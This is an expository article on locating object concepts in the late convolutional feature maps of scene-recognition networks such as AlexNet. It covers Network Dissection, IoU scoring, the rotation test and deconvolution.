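# Locating distributed concept representations in late convolutional feature maps of scene-recognition networks

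## Scene classifiers, feature maps and what it means to locate a concept

A scene classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns the kind of place it shows, such as a bedroom, a street or an airport terminal. Most are convolutional networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a set of small response grids from the layer before it. The last few layers of a trained scene classifier contain responses that line up with beds, lamps, cars and people, even though the training labels name only places. Researchers want to know whether those layers represent a concept such as "bed" in one grid, in a handful, or in a pattern across hundreds.

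### A bedroom photograph in AlexNet

AlexNet, the 2012 network used in many of the early experiments, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It is tiny by current standards, which is part of its appeal, because a person can look through every grid in its last convolutional layer by eye.

In this example, a scene classifier receives a colour photograph of a bedroom, shrunk to 227 by 227 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small block of learned weights measuring 11 by 11 pixels and three colours deep. The network places a filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter four pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the photograph. This produces a feature map (many papers call it a channel or a "unit"), which is a grid of 55 by 55 numbers,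 one per position. The 96 filters produce 96 feature maps. A function called a ReLU then replaces the negative numbers with zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so each map is positive where its filter's pattern appears in the bedroom and zero elsewhere. In the first layer, the pattern is something like an edge or a patch of colour.

Pooling comes next. It keeps the largest number in each small neighbourhood of a map, which shrinks the grid from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27. The second layer's filters then run over the stack of maps in place of the pixels, and so on upwards. Zhou (2018), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis from MIT, gives the sizes:

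| Layer | Feature maps | Grid | Receptive field in theory (pixels) | Receptive field as measured (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55×55 | | |
| pool1 | 96 | 27×27 | 19 | 18 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27×27 | | |
| pool2 | 256 | 13×13 | 67 | 37 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13×13 | 99 | 52 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13×13 | 131 | 60 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13×13 | | |
| pool5 | 256 | 6×6 | 195 | 72 |

The receptive field is the part of the photograph that can influence one number in a feature map. It grows with depth because each filter covers several positions of the layer below. By pool5 its calculated size is a square 195 pixels wide, which is most of the photograph. To measure how much of that square matters in practice, Zhou took the images that activated a map most strongly, covered each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the response changed. The region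 that affected the response was about 72 pixels wide, give or take 20. That is roughly a third of the photograph's width, which is enough for a lamp or a pillow but often too little for a double bed seen from its foot.

Conv5, the usual choice of late layer, describes the bedroom with 256 maps of 13 by 13 positions, spaced 16 pixels apart in the image. The spatial layout disappears after pool5, because two fully connected layers of 4,096 numbers each mix every position of every map. An output layer then computes one score per scene class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. *Places* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlexNet, trained on the paper's 365 scene classes, ranks the correct label first for 53.17% of validation images and in its top five for 82.89%. Some of the answers counted as wrong are reasonable, because one photograph can fit several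 scene classes.

### Why scenes make a good test case

Zhou argues that meaningful parts are easier to identify in a network trained to recognise scenes than in one trained to recognise faces. The parts of a face with names are the mouth, nose and eyes, but the parts that help recognition might be quite different, so a researcher who failed to find a "nose" map would have learned little. The parts of a scene are objects, such as the bed, side table, lamp, walls and floor of a bedroom. People have words for these objects, and the same ones recur across many scenes in loose arrangements.

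Zhou also tested whether objects matter to the classifier's answer. The procedure started with a correctly classified photograph whose objects had been outlined by hand. It repeatedly deleted the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. For bedrooms, the remaining image still contained the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, it still contained a bookcase in 96% of cases.

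Some feature maps in scene classifiers also respond to particular objects. Zhou studied an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier dataset with 205 scene classes. Crowd workers looked at the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each pool5 map and named what the regions had in common. Fifteen of the 256 maps responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The number of maps per object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often the object appears in scene photographs, but strongly (0.84) with the number of scene classes for which that object is the best clue.

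That second correlation partly explains the result. Labeling an image "bedroom" is nearly the same as labeling it "contains a bed", so training on scenes indirectly supplies object supervision, at least for objects that help identify a scene. It is less clear why a classifier would represent chairs, which could be in almost any room.

### The photographs and their labels

The standard version of Places365, the main training set, has 1,803,460 training photographs, with between 3,068 and 5,000 per scene class. Zhou and colleagues collected the pictures from image search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm the class. A worker assigned to "cliff" saw one picture after another and pressed a key when it showed a cliff, and nobody outlined or named the objects in the pictures.

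ADE20K supplies the object outlines that Places365 lacks. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes 20,210 training images, 2,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. A single expert annotator outlined and named everything in them, adding new names as needed. The list reached 3,169 classes, of which 2,693 are objects or "stuff" (sky, grass, wall) and 476 are parts of objects, such as the headboard of a bed. An average image contains 19.5 separate things from 10.5 classes. The outlines become pixel masks, which record what each pixel belongs to.

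The dataset is best known for its use in scene parsing, the task of labelling every pixel of an image with a class. The scene-parsing benchmark uses only the 150 classes that cover the most pixels. The images also have scene labels, and *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (2019) reports 1,055 scene classes.

The masks are good, but each reflects one person's reading of the picture. Zhou and colleagues had the annotator redo 61 images after six months, and 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The remaining differences were split almost evenly between differently drawn outlines, different names for the same thing (a "car" that became a "truck") and objects missing from one of the two versions. Two outside annotators who labelled 20 of the images disagreed with the original on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. A mismatch between a feature map and a mask may therefore be partly due to errors in the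 mask.

Broden is a probing dataset, which researchers use to find out what a trained network responds to. It merges ADE20K with four other annotated collections: Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part for objects and parts, OpenSurfaces for materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. (Its counts per category add up to 1,376, so some words probably belong to more than one.) Every concept is an English word with at least ten example images, and a pixel can have several labels. For example, Broden labels a pixel from Pascal-Part's "left front cat leg" as cat, as leg and, if the cat is black, as black. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so they don't show where in the image a concept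 appears.

*Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Xie, Sarker and colleagues, 2017), the study that started the search for sets of maps, examines a scene classifier. Xie and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places365 and continued training it on ADE20K photographs from the 16 scene classes with at least 99 images each. The resulting network outputs one of 16 scene names and does not label the objects in a photograph. The researchers used the pixel masks only after training, to find which conv5 maps respond where a bed appears. Finding beds inside a network that labels every pixel would be much less surprising, because that network would have been trained directly to recognize them.

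### One map or many

The terms "local" and "distributed" are older than convolutional networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local when one computing element stands for one entity, and distributed when a pattern of activity over many elements stands for each entity and each element helps represent many entities. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) treats these as the ends of a range of theories, from those with a single neuron per concept to those that spread each concept over a large part of the cortex.

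In feature maps, "bed" has a localised representation if a single map responds to beds and little else. It has a distributed representation if several maps represent it jointly, and those maps may also represent other concepts. Xie and colleagues cite Hinton and start from the idea of distributed coding, so they use a greedy search to assemble a small set of maps for each object. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) also expect partly distributed codes, but they score maps one at a time because they want to measure how far a layer departs from one concept per map.

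Comparing the number of concepts with the number of maps gives a simple reason to expect distributed codes. The 800 photographs that Xie and colleagues analysed contain 370 distinct concepts, but conv5 has only 256 maps. With one concept per map, at least 114 concepts would have no map of their own. The actual shortage is greater, because in Zhou's Places205 network 115 of the 256 pool5 maps did not detect objects and 15 detected buildings. Combinations are far more plentiful than single maps, since 256 maps form 32,640 pairs. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* makes the same point about efficiency using the example of a big, yellow Volkswagen. Having a neuron for each such combination would be wasteful when size, colour and make can each have their own.

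The argument shows that the concepts in a long list can't each have a feature map to themselves. It doesn't show that the network encodes every concept in the list, and there is little reason to think it does, since 210 of the 370 concepts appear in only one of the 16 scene classes and many of those are rare even there. It also doesn't show how any particular concept is encoded. Beds could have a map to themselves, while toasters share maps with other concepts or aren't encoded at all.

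A drawback of sharing, Hinton and colleagues observe, is that two concepts are hard to represent at once if they are alternative patterns over the same elements. A bedroom, for example, contains both a bed and a lamp. A convolutional layer partly avoids this problem because each of its 169 positions has its own list of 256 numbers, so the bed and the lamp can have their patterns in different places. Where the lamp stands right beside the bed, the receptive fields overlap and the patterns can mix.

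In real maps, the distinction between localised and distributed codes depends on how finely the vocabulary divides concepts and on which responses are examined. The six lamp maps in Zhou's network each respond to a particular type of lamp, so they form a distributed code for "lamp" and perhaps six localised codes for types of lamp. The workers who named those maps saw only the strongest responses, and a map might also respond weakly to other things.

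The opposite complication is the polysemantic map, which responds to several unrelated concepts. In Zhou's thesis, one map in GoogLeNet, a deeper network also trained on Places365, responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. Another responds to horses and dogs, a milder case because "four-legged animal" would cover both. A polysemantic map can score well for a concept without reliably indicating it. When the ellipsoid-and-jet map is active, for example, we can't tell from the map alone which of the two is in the picture.

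### What "locating" a concept can mean

Saying that researchers have located "bed" in conv5 could mean any of three things. It could mean that the layer contains the information, so that some calculation on its 256 maps gives high values over beds and low values elsewhere. It could mean that the researchers know how many maps that calculation needs. Or it could mean that the network uses those maps when it classifies a scene as a bedroom.

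These don't always occur together. A calculation that uses all 256 maps may find beds very well, but that doesn't show whether three maps would have been enough. A single map may follow the floor almost perfectly, yet the later layers may give it almost no weight because nearly every indoor scene has a floor. Removing the map and checking whether the answer changes would test whether the network relies on it. Zhou's deletion experiment removed objects from the photograph instead, so it is good evidence that the bed matters to the answer, but it doesn't show which maps carry that influence.

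### Intersection over union

Most of the scores in this field come from one formula. Let $A$ be the set of pixels that an object's mask covers and $B$ the set of pixels that a feature map, or a group of maps, picks out. Then

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This is the intersection over union, or Jaccard index, which is the number of pixels the two regions share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

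In a toy image of 10 by 10 pixels, the bed's mask covers 30 pixels and a feature map picks out 20, of which 15 are on the bed. The two regions share 15 pixels and together cover 30 + 20 − 15 = 35, so the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. Both the 5 pixels picked out beyond the bed and the 15 bed pixels missed lower the IoU. Late layers are at a further disadvantage because their positions are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, so the region they pick out is blurry at the edges and can't follow the outline of a lamp stand.

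How good a score is also depends on the object's size. A useless map that selects the entire toy image scores 30/100, or 0.30, for the bed, but only 0.02 for a lamp of 2 pixels. A score of 0.3 is therefore much more impressive for a lamp than for a wall that fills a third of the picture.

The formula also doesn't specify which images to include. This matters if a second toy image contains a sofa but no bed, and the same map picks out 10 pixels of the sofa. Bau and colleagues total the shared pixels and the covered pixels over the whole dataset, then divide the first total by the second, so their score for "bed" falls to 15/(35 + 10), or 0.33. Xie and colleagues compute a separate score for each object in each image where it appears, so they leave out the second image and the score stays at 0.43. Their version measures how well the chosen maps cover a bed that is known to be there, and doesn't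 penalize false alarms in images without one.

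## Scoring one feature map at a time

The most direct way to look for "bed" in a late layer is to check each feature map for a response to beds. Researchers first did this by showing people pictures, and later by comparing each map with annotated images. Both methods identify many maps in scene classifiers that match an object. Neither tests whether the network also represents that object outside the matching map.

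### Naming maps by hand

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) compares two networks with the AlexNet design. One, the Places205 network described in Zhou's thesis, was trained on 2.4 million scene photographs. The other was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 object classes, many of them animals.

A crowd worker named the theme shared by a map's 60 strongest image regions, marked the regions that didn't fit, and put the theme into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. The worker also had to reject three decoy images before submitting the task. A map's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. Map 13 of pool5, labelled "lamps", had a precision of 84%, while map 112, "pool table", had 70%. Zhou and colleagues compared the types of concept in each layer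 using only maps with a precision above 75%, which was about 60% of them.

The Places network had more maps that detected objects, while the ImageNet network had more that detected object parts. Zhou, in *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, counts 151 object detectors among the 256 pool5 maps of the Places network and 59 in the ImageNet network. (The 115 non-object maps in the 2015 paper would leave 141 for the Places network, so the exact number is uncertain.) The ImageNet network had fewer object detectors even though it was the only one trained on object labels. A plausible reason is that each network recognizes its classes by their components, so the Places network uses objects to recognize scenes and the ImageNet network uses parts to recognize objects. ImageNet's labels still influenced its network's maps, since 15 pool5 maps detected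 dogs and several more detected dog bodies or legs.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the Places maps outline objects in SUN, another set of annotated scene photographs. Beds scored highest among the examples they show, with an IoU of 0.25. Buildings reached 0.15, mountains and sofas 0.11, wardrobes 0.04 and washing machines 0.03. Average precision, which depends on how the responses rank and needs no fixed cut-off, was much higher, at 81% for beds and 34% for washing machines. The strongest responses were therefore often in the right place, even where the region above the cut-off outlined the object poorly.

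Hand labelling is slow, and the networks that came after AlexNet have far more maps. It also covers only each map's strongest responses.

### Network Dissection step by step

Network Dissection, developed by Bau and colleagues, replaces the crowd workers with Broden's annotations. It scores how well each feature map outlines each concept in Broden. It needs no training or changes to the network.

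The method first runs all of Broden's images through the network and stores each map's responses. Each conv5 map in AlexNet produces 169 numbers per image.

Each map then gets its own threshold. For map $k$, the threshold $T_k$ is the value that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, counted over all positions in all images:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each map needs its own threshold because some maps produce much larger values than others. The 0.5% cut-off is strict, leaving an average of 0.85 positions per image on a 13 by 13 grid. A typical map therefore has no responses above its threshold in many images and a small cluster in a few.

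Next, the method enlarges the grid to the size of the annotation mask. It places each grid value at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the values between neighbouring positions by bilinear interpolation. The pixels with values at or above $T_k$ form the region $M_k(x)$ that the map selects in image $x$.

The method then compares this region with the mask $L_c(x)$ of concept $c$, using the dataset-wide IoU described earlier:

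$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums leave out images that have no annotations of the concept's category. For instance, a texture photograph in which nobody outlined the objects can't count against a bed map, though a kitchen with outlined objects but no bed can.

If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the map counts as a detector for the concept. If a map exceeds the threshold for several concepts, it keeps only the label with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the different concepts its maps detect, which they call the number of unique detectors. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, 81 of the 256 conv5 maps are object detectors, and they cover 40 different objects.

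The number of unique detectors measures how many concepts have at least one matching map. Fifteen building maps count as one unique detector, and a map that matches both "horse" and "dog" appears under only one of them. The count therefore leaves out how many maps match each concept and how many concepts each map matches, both of which matter for the choice between localised and distributed codes.

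### The highest score a map can reach

The 0.5% cut-off puts a ceiling on the score, and the ceiling is low for concepts that cover a lot of the picture. Suppose a map picks out a share $q = 0.005$ of all pixels and a concept covers a larger share $p$. The overlap can't exceed $q$, because the map picks out no more than that. The union can't be smaller than $p$, because the concept alone covers that much. So

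$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{q}{p} = \frac{0.005}{p}$$

A map reaches this limit if every pixel it picks out lies on the concept. Such a map scores 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels and 0.04 for one that covers 12.5%. For larger concepts, no map can be a detector. When $p$ is less than 0.005, the limit becomes $p/0.005$, which falls below 0.04 for concepts that cover less than 0.02% of the pixels.

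The same arithmetic shows how accurate a map must be to pass. If a fraction $f$ of its region lies on the concept, the overlap is $qf$ and the union is $q + p - qf$. Setting the IoU to 0.04 and solving for $f$ gives the last column:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the map's region that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
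| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible |

If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a map that fired at random would have 5% of its region on that concept. A map needs 42% to pass, so one that passes is selective for the concept. If the concept covers only 1% of the pixels, a map needs just 12%, and the other 88% of its region can lie on something else. A single threshold of 0.04 is therefore lenient for small concepts such as lamps and strict for large ones such as walls.

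All of this assumes that the map fires on 0.5% of the pixels that enter the score, which may not be true. The method sets the threshold using all of Broden, but the sums include only images with annotations in the concept's category. A map that responds mostly to objects could fire on 1% of the pixels in images with object annotations, which would double its ceiling. Interpolation also changes the share slightly, because the method sets the threshold on grid values and then applies it to the enlarged map.

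A looser cut-off would raise the ceiling but make the labels less specific. Zhou and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0.25% to 4% in their extended version of the method. At looser cut-offs, more maps received labels for colours, textures and other generic concepts. One map was selective for paintings and another for horses, but at a loose cut-off the best label for both was "brown". At cut-offs tighter than 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. The method deliberately uses a strict cut-off to examine each map where it is most selective, which leaves the great majority of the map's responses unexamined.

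*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used 1%, which doubles the ceiling, and kept the requirement of 0.04. It also took the concept masks from a segmentation network instead of human annotators. In VGG-16, a deeper network trained on Places365, the 512 maps of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These counts aren't directly comparable with those from 2017.

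### Do people agree with the labels?

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues again used the Places205 AlexNet and crowd workers. Each rater saw 15 images with a map's most strongly activating patches highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the maps earlier, but raters didn't know which. The test covered only "interpretable" maps, meaning those for which raters had accepted the human description.

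| Layer | Interpretable maps | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels work best in conv5, the layer of most interest here. People described 114 of its 194 interpretable maps as responding to objects, and Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for those maps. Raters accepted only 39% for the 23 texture maps. The labels do poorly in conv1 because Broden's colours and textures often don't describe the patterns there. Some of the labels that raters rejected were still close to the human descriptions. For example, the method labelled one conv4 map "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

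The 71% applies only to maps that people could already interpret. Of all 256 conv5 maps, about 138, or 54%, had an accepted label. The raters also judged only the 15 strongest images for each map, an even narrower sample than the top 0.5% of responses, so a label that describes those images well may not describe the next thousand.

### What changes the number of detectors

An automatic score let researchers compare dozens of networks, and the training task made a large difference. Bau and colleagues rank Places365 first among the supervised tasks, followed by Places205 and ImageNet, which agrees with the count by hand. Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or to predict the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour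 detectors, presumably because its input had no colour.

Part of Places' lead over ImageNet may come from how concepts are measured. Broden's vocabulary suits scene photographs because ADE20K is one of its sources, and a network with 15 dog maps gets credit for only one concept even if each map prefers a different kind of dog. But the people who labelled maps in 2015 could write any word they liked, and they found the same ordering.

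Deeper networks had more unique detectors. In the extended comparison, ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. These networks also differ in how many maps their last layer has, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of maps, VGG ranked first. The evidence for an effect of depth is stronger within a single network, where object detectors become more common in later layers. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer matches the most object classes, while matches to object parts peak two layers earlier.

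The shortage of maps described earlier explains some of the missing concepts, but not all of them. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened conv5 from 256 maps to 768, and connected each map's average response directly to the scene classes. Accuracy on Places365 fell by only half a point, and the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 maps, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that scene classification has no use for more. However, the extra maps may not account for all of the initial gain, because the experiment also removed the fully connected layers. Without those layers, the classifier can only add up the maps' averages, which may encourage the network to give each map a clear meaning.

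Batch normalisation rescales a layer's responses during training to keep them in a steady range, and it usually speeds up training. In the Places205 AlexNet, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but markedly reduced the number of detectors. Dropout switches off connections at random during training. Training without it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Three repeats from different random starting weights produced similar numbers of detectors, so the differences between training methods are probably not due only to chance.

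Retraining changes what individual maps respond to. When Zhou and colleagues continued training the ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 maps kept their concept. Others came to respond to something that looked similar. Two dog maps became maps for horses and cows, and a map for white dogs became one for waterfalls. The network that Xie and colleagues studied was also trained further, so a label found for a map in the original Places365 network may no longer apply to the same map in their network.

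### The rotation test

The 256 numbers at each conv5 position are a point in a 256-dimensional space, and each feature map is one axis of that space. A researcher could also read the layer along another direction by taking a weighted sum of the maps. Perhaps concepts turn up along nearly every direction, in which case a bed map would be no more remarkable than a random mixture that happens to respond to beds. Szegedy and colleagues reported something like this in 2013, when they found that random combinations of late units were as interpretable as the units themselves.

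Bau and colleagues tested the idea by rotating the axes. In a toy layer with a bed map and a lamp map, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

$$m_1 = 0.71\,\text{bed} - 0.71\,\text{lamp}, \qquad m_2 = 0.71\,\text{bed} + 0.71\,\text{lamp}$$

The second mixture responds to both beds and lamps, and neither mixture follows a single object. No information is lost, because the original maps can be recovered from the two mixtures (adding them and multiplying by 0.71 gives back the bed map). In conv5 the rotation is a random 256 by 256 matrix $Q$, drawn uniformly from all rotations. Each new map then mixes all 256 old ones, typically with weights of about one-sixteenth.

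If $f(x)$ is the output of conv5 and $g$ is the rest of the network, the rotated layer is $Qf(x)$. A new upper network can undo the rotation before it does anything else:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\mathsf T} r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated network gives the same answer as the original for every photograph, but its conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations gave intermediate counts, which fell as the angle grew.

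Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and on one trained on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and by more in the Places365 network, which started with more. They also tested whether a network can learn from rotated maps in practice, since an upper network that undoes the rotation exactly is a mathematical construction. They froze the Places365 network up to pool5 and trained new fully connected layers, once on the ordinary maps and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the ordinary maps and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

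The same experiment shows that judging maps by eye can mislead. Under rotation, the best mixture for "head" had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original map. This may be why the 2013 study found no difference between units and random mixtures.

The test is good evidence that training puts concepts onto single feature maps far more often than would happen by chance, even though the network doesn't need this to be accurate. This justifies examining feature maps individually.

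The test does not show that one map is enough for a concept, because it compares single maps only with random mixtures of 256 maps, which are a weak baseline. Suppose that conv5 represents beds with five maps, for headboards, pillows, blankets, mattresses and bed legs. Each might pass the 0.04 threshold for "bed", and a random rotation would destroy all five matches, just as it would destroy the match of a single perfect bed map. A well-chosen sum of the five could still outline beds much better than any one of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased in this way and will not find a group of maps that jointly represent a concept. In a direct follow-up on this point, *Net2Vec* (2018) keeps the 0.5% cut-off for single maps and then learns weighted combinations of them.

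### Why the axes are special

The rotation test shows that the raw axes differ from other axes, but not why. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) attributes the difference to the ReLU.

A ReLU works on each map separately, so it treats the axes differently from all other directions. Suppose two maps have the values 2 and −1 at some position. The ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0), and a rotation by 45 degrees then gives (1.41, 1.41). Rotating first gives (2.12, 0.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The order therefore matters for this rotation, but not for swapping the two maps or multiplying one of them by a positive number.

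In general, Godfrey and colleagues look for every invertible matrix $A$ that has a partner $B$ with

$$\text{ReLU}(Az) = B\,\text{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

They prove that the only such matrices reorder the maps and rescale them by positive factors. These are exactly the operations that map the set of positive axes onto itself, so the network's design privileges the axes even before training. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix would qualify, and no direction would be privileged.

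This is consistent with the claim that rotation doesn't hurt performance, because the two results concern different places in the network. Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's output, which the next layer can undo, but later layers generally can't undo a rotation applied before the ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues tested such rotations in a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny object photographs, and then retrained the later layers. The rotated versions lost significantly more accuracy than versions whose maps they had only shuffled and rescaled.

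The account predicts that without a ReLU, single maps should be no easier to interpret than mixtures. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three ImageNet networks:

- In an ordinary ResNet-50, interpretable maps became rarer as the rotation increased, as they had in AlexNet.
- In a ResNet-50 retrained without the ReLU at the output of its residual blocks (the units from which a ResNet is built), rotation made no difference.
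- In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function there, interpretable maps became more common under rotation.

The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable maps to begin with. The theory predicted this correctly, and it should apply to AlexNet's conv5, which has a ReLU. But the theory is incomplete, because it doesn't explain the increase in ConvNeXt or the similar increase inside the residual blocks of the ResNets. It also doesn't explain why the privileged axes should line up with things like beds and lamps. Something about the task or the photographs must also matter for that, as the differences between Places and ImageNet training suggest.

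### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single maps represent concepts and treats Network Dissection as the main evidence against his view. He argues that its IoU threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any map, while up to 37 maps match "airplane". Freiesleben also holds that a map needs more than a matching response to represent a concept. Removing the map should also disrupt whatever the concept contributes to the network's answer, which has to be tested with removal experiments.

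Bau and colleagues write that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. This is a fair defence of comparisons such as "Places training gives more detectors than ImageNet training". But the claim that a particular map detects beds can still be true at a threshold of 0.04 and false at 0.10.

The complaint about low scores is weaker than it looks, because the 0.5% activation rate limits how high the IoU can go. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a map with no false alarms scores 0.1, so no map at that rate can reach 0.3. For a small object, though, a score just over 0.04 is weak evidence, because most of the map's active region may lie outside the object. A threshold adjusted for each concept's size would meet the objection better than any single number. Researchers have since compared IoU with other metrics.

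The 37 airplane maps are harder to explain away. They might divide airplanes into types, as the lamp maps seem to divide lamps, and Zhou and colleagues observe that detectors for the same object respond most strongly to different appearances of it. Even then, only the group as a whole would represent "airplane" as Broden defines it, and no single map would have a localised representation of the concept.

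An airplane map in VGG-16 has an IoU of 0.09 at the 1% cut-off. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which was not used to train the network, with a simple threshold on the map's peak response to separate the two airplane classes from the other 998. The balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%. That is impressive for one map out of 512 in a network trained without airplane labels. But if the error rates are equal for both groups, the threshold also flags about 14% of the other images. In a collection with equal numbers from all 1,000 classes, only about one in 85 flagged images would contain an airplane.

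## Tracing feature maps back to image pixels

An object's mask marks individual pixels, but a conv5 map in AlexNet has only 169 values. Computing an IoU between them requires deciding which pixels each value corresponds to. Network Dissection does this by upsampling, which stretches the map over the photograph. Xie and colleagues use deconvolution, which runs the network's layers in reverse. Their recognition scores therefore depend on the deconvolutions, and there is good evidence that deconvolutions show less about a feature map than they appear to.

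### Upsampling

Network Dissection upsamples a feature map by filling the gaps between its values with weighted averages, which produces a smooth blob. If two neighbouring positions have the values 4 and 0, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 3.

The map's values are the only information from the photograph used to produce the blob. The method centres each value on its receptive field, which assumes that the cause of a response lies near that centre. This is usually roughly right in a convolutional network, but a pillow off to one side may have caused the response.

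### Deconvolution step by step

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced deconvolution as a way to inspect a trained network. The photograph first passes forward through the network, and each max-pooling layer records which position in each neighbourhood had the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.

To trace one conv5 map, a researcher keeps its values, sets the other 255 maps to zero, and sends the result back down through three operations:

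1. **Unpooling** (only where the forward pass pooled). Each value returns to the position that the switch recorded, and the rest of the neighbourhood gets zeros. If pooling reduced (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4) to 0.9, a returning value of 3 becomes (0, 3, 0, 0).
2. **Rectification.** The signal passes through a ReLU.
3. **Filtering.** The layer's own filters, transposed, spread each value over the positions that fed into it. In practice this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

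These operations repeat layer by layer. In AlexNet, the signal passes through the filters of conv5, conv4 and conv3, expands from 13 by 13 to 27 by 27 positions, passes through the filters of conv2, and expands again to 55 by 55. The filters of conv1 then turn it into a colour image the size of the photograph.

Zeiler and Fergus kept only one activation from one map. Xie and colleagues projected whole maps and added the projections together in their greedy search for a set of maps.

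For one map in the fifth layer, the nine image patches with the strongest responses seemed to have little in common, but their projections all showed grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also moved a grey square over three photographs and recorded the total activity of the strongest map in that layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, such as a dog's face. This is good evidence that the projections show the part of the image that the map responds to, at least when the response is strong.

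### Deconvolution and the gradient

The gradient of a map's activity with respect to a pixel measures how much the activity would change if the pixel changed slightly. Computing it also requires a backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that this pass uses the same transposed filters and switches as deconvolution and differs only at the ReLU.

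Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it in the backward pass. The gradient method keeps $R$ if $z$ was positive, because a ReLU that output zero doesn't respond to small changes in its input. Deconvolution keeps $R$ if $R$ itself is positive, regardless of $z$. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, combines the two rules and keeps $R$ only if both $z$ and $R$ are positive.

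| Forward value $z$ | Returning signal $R$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

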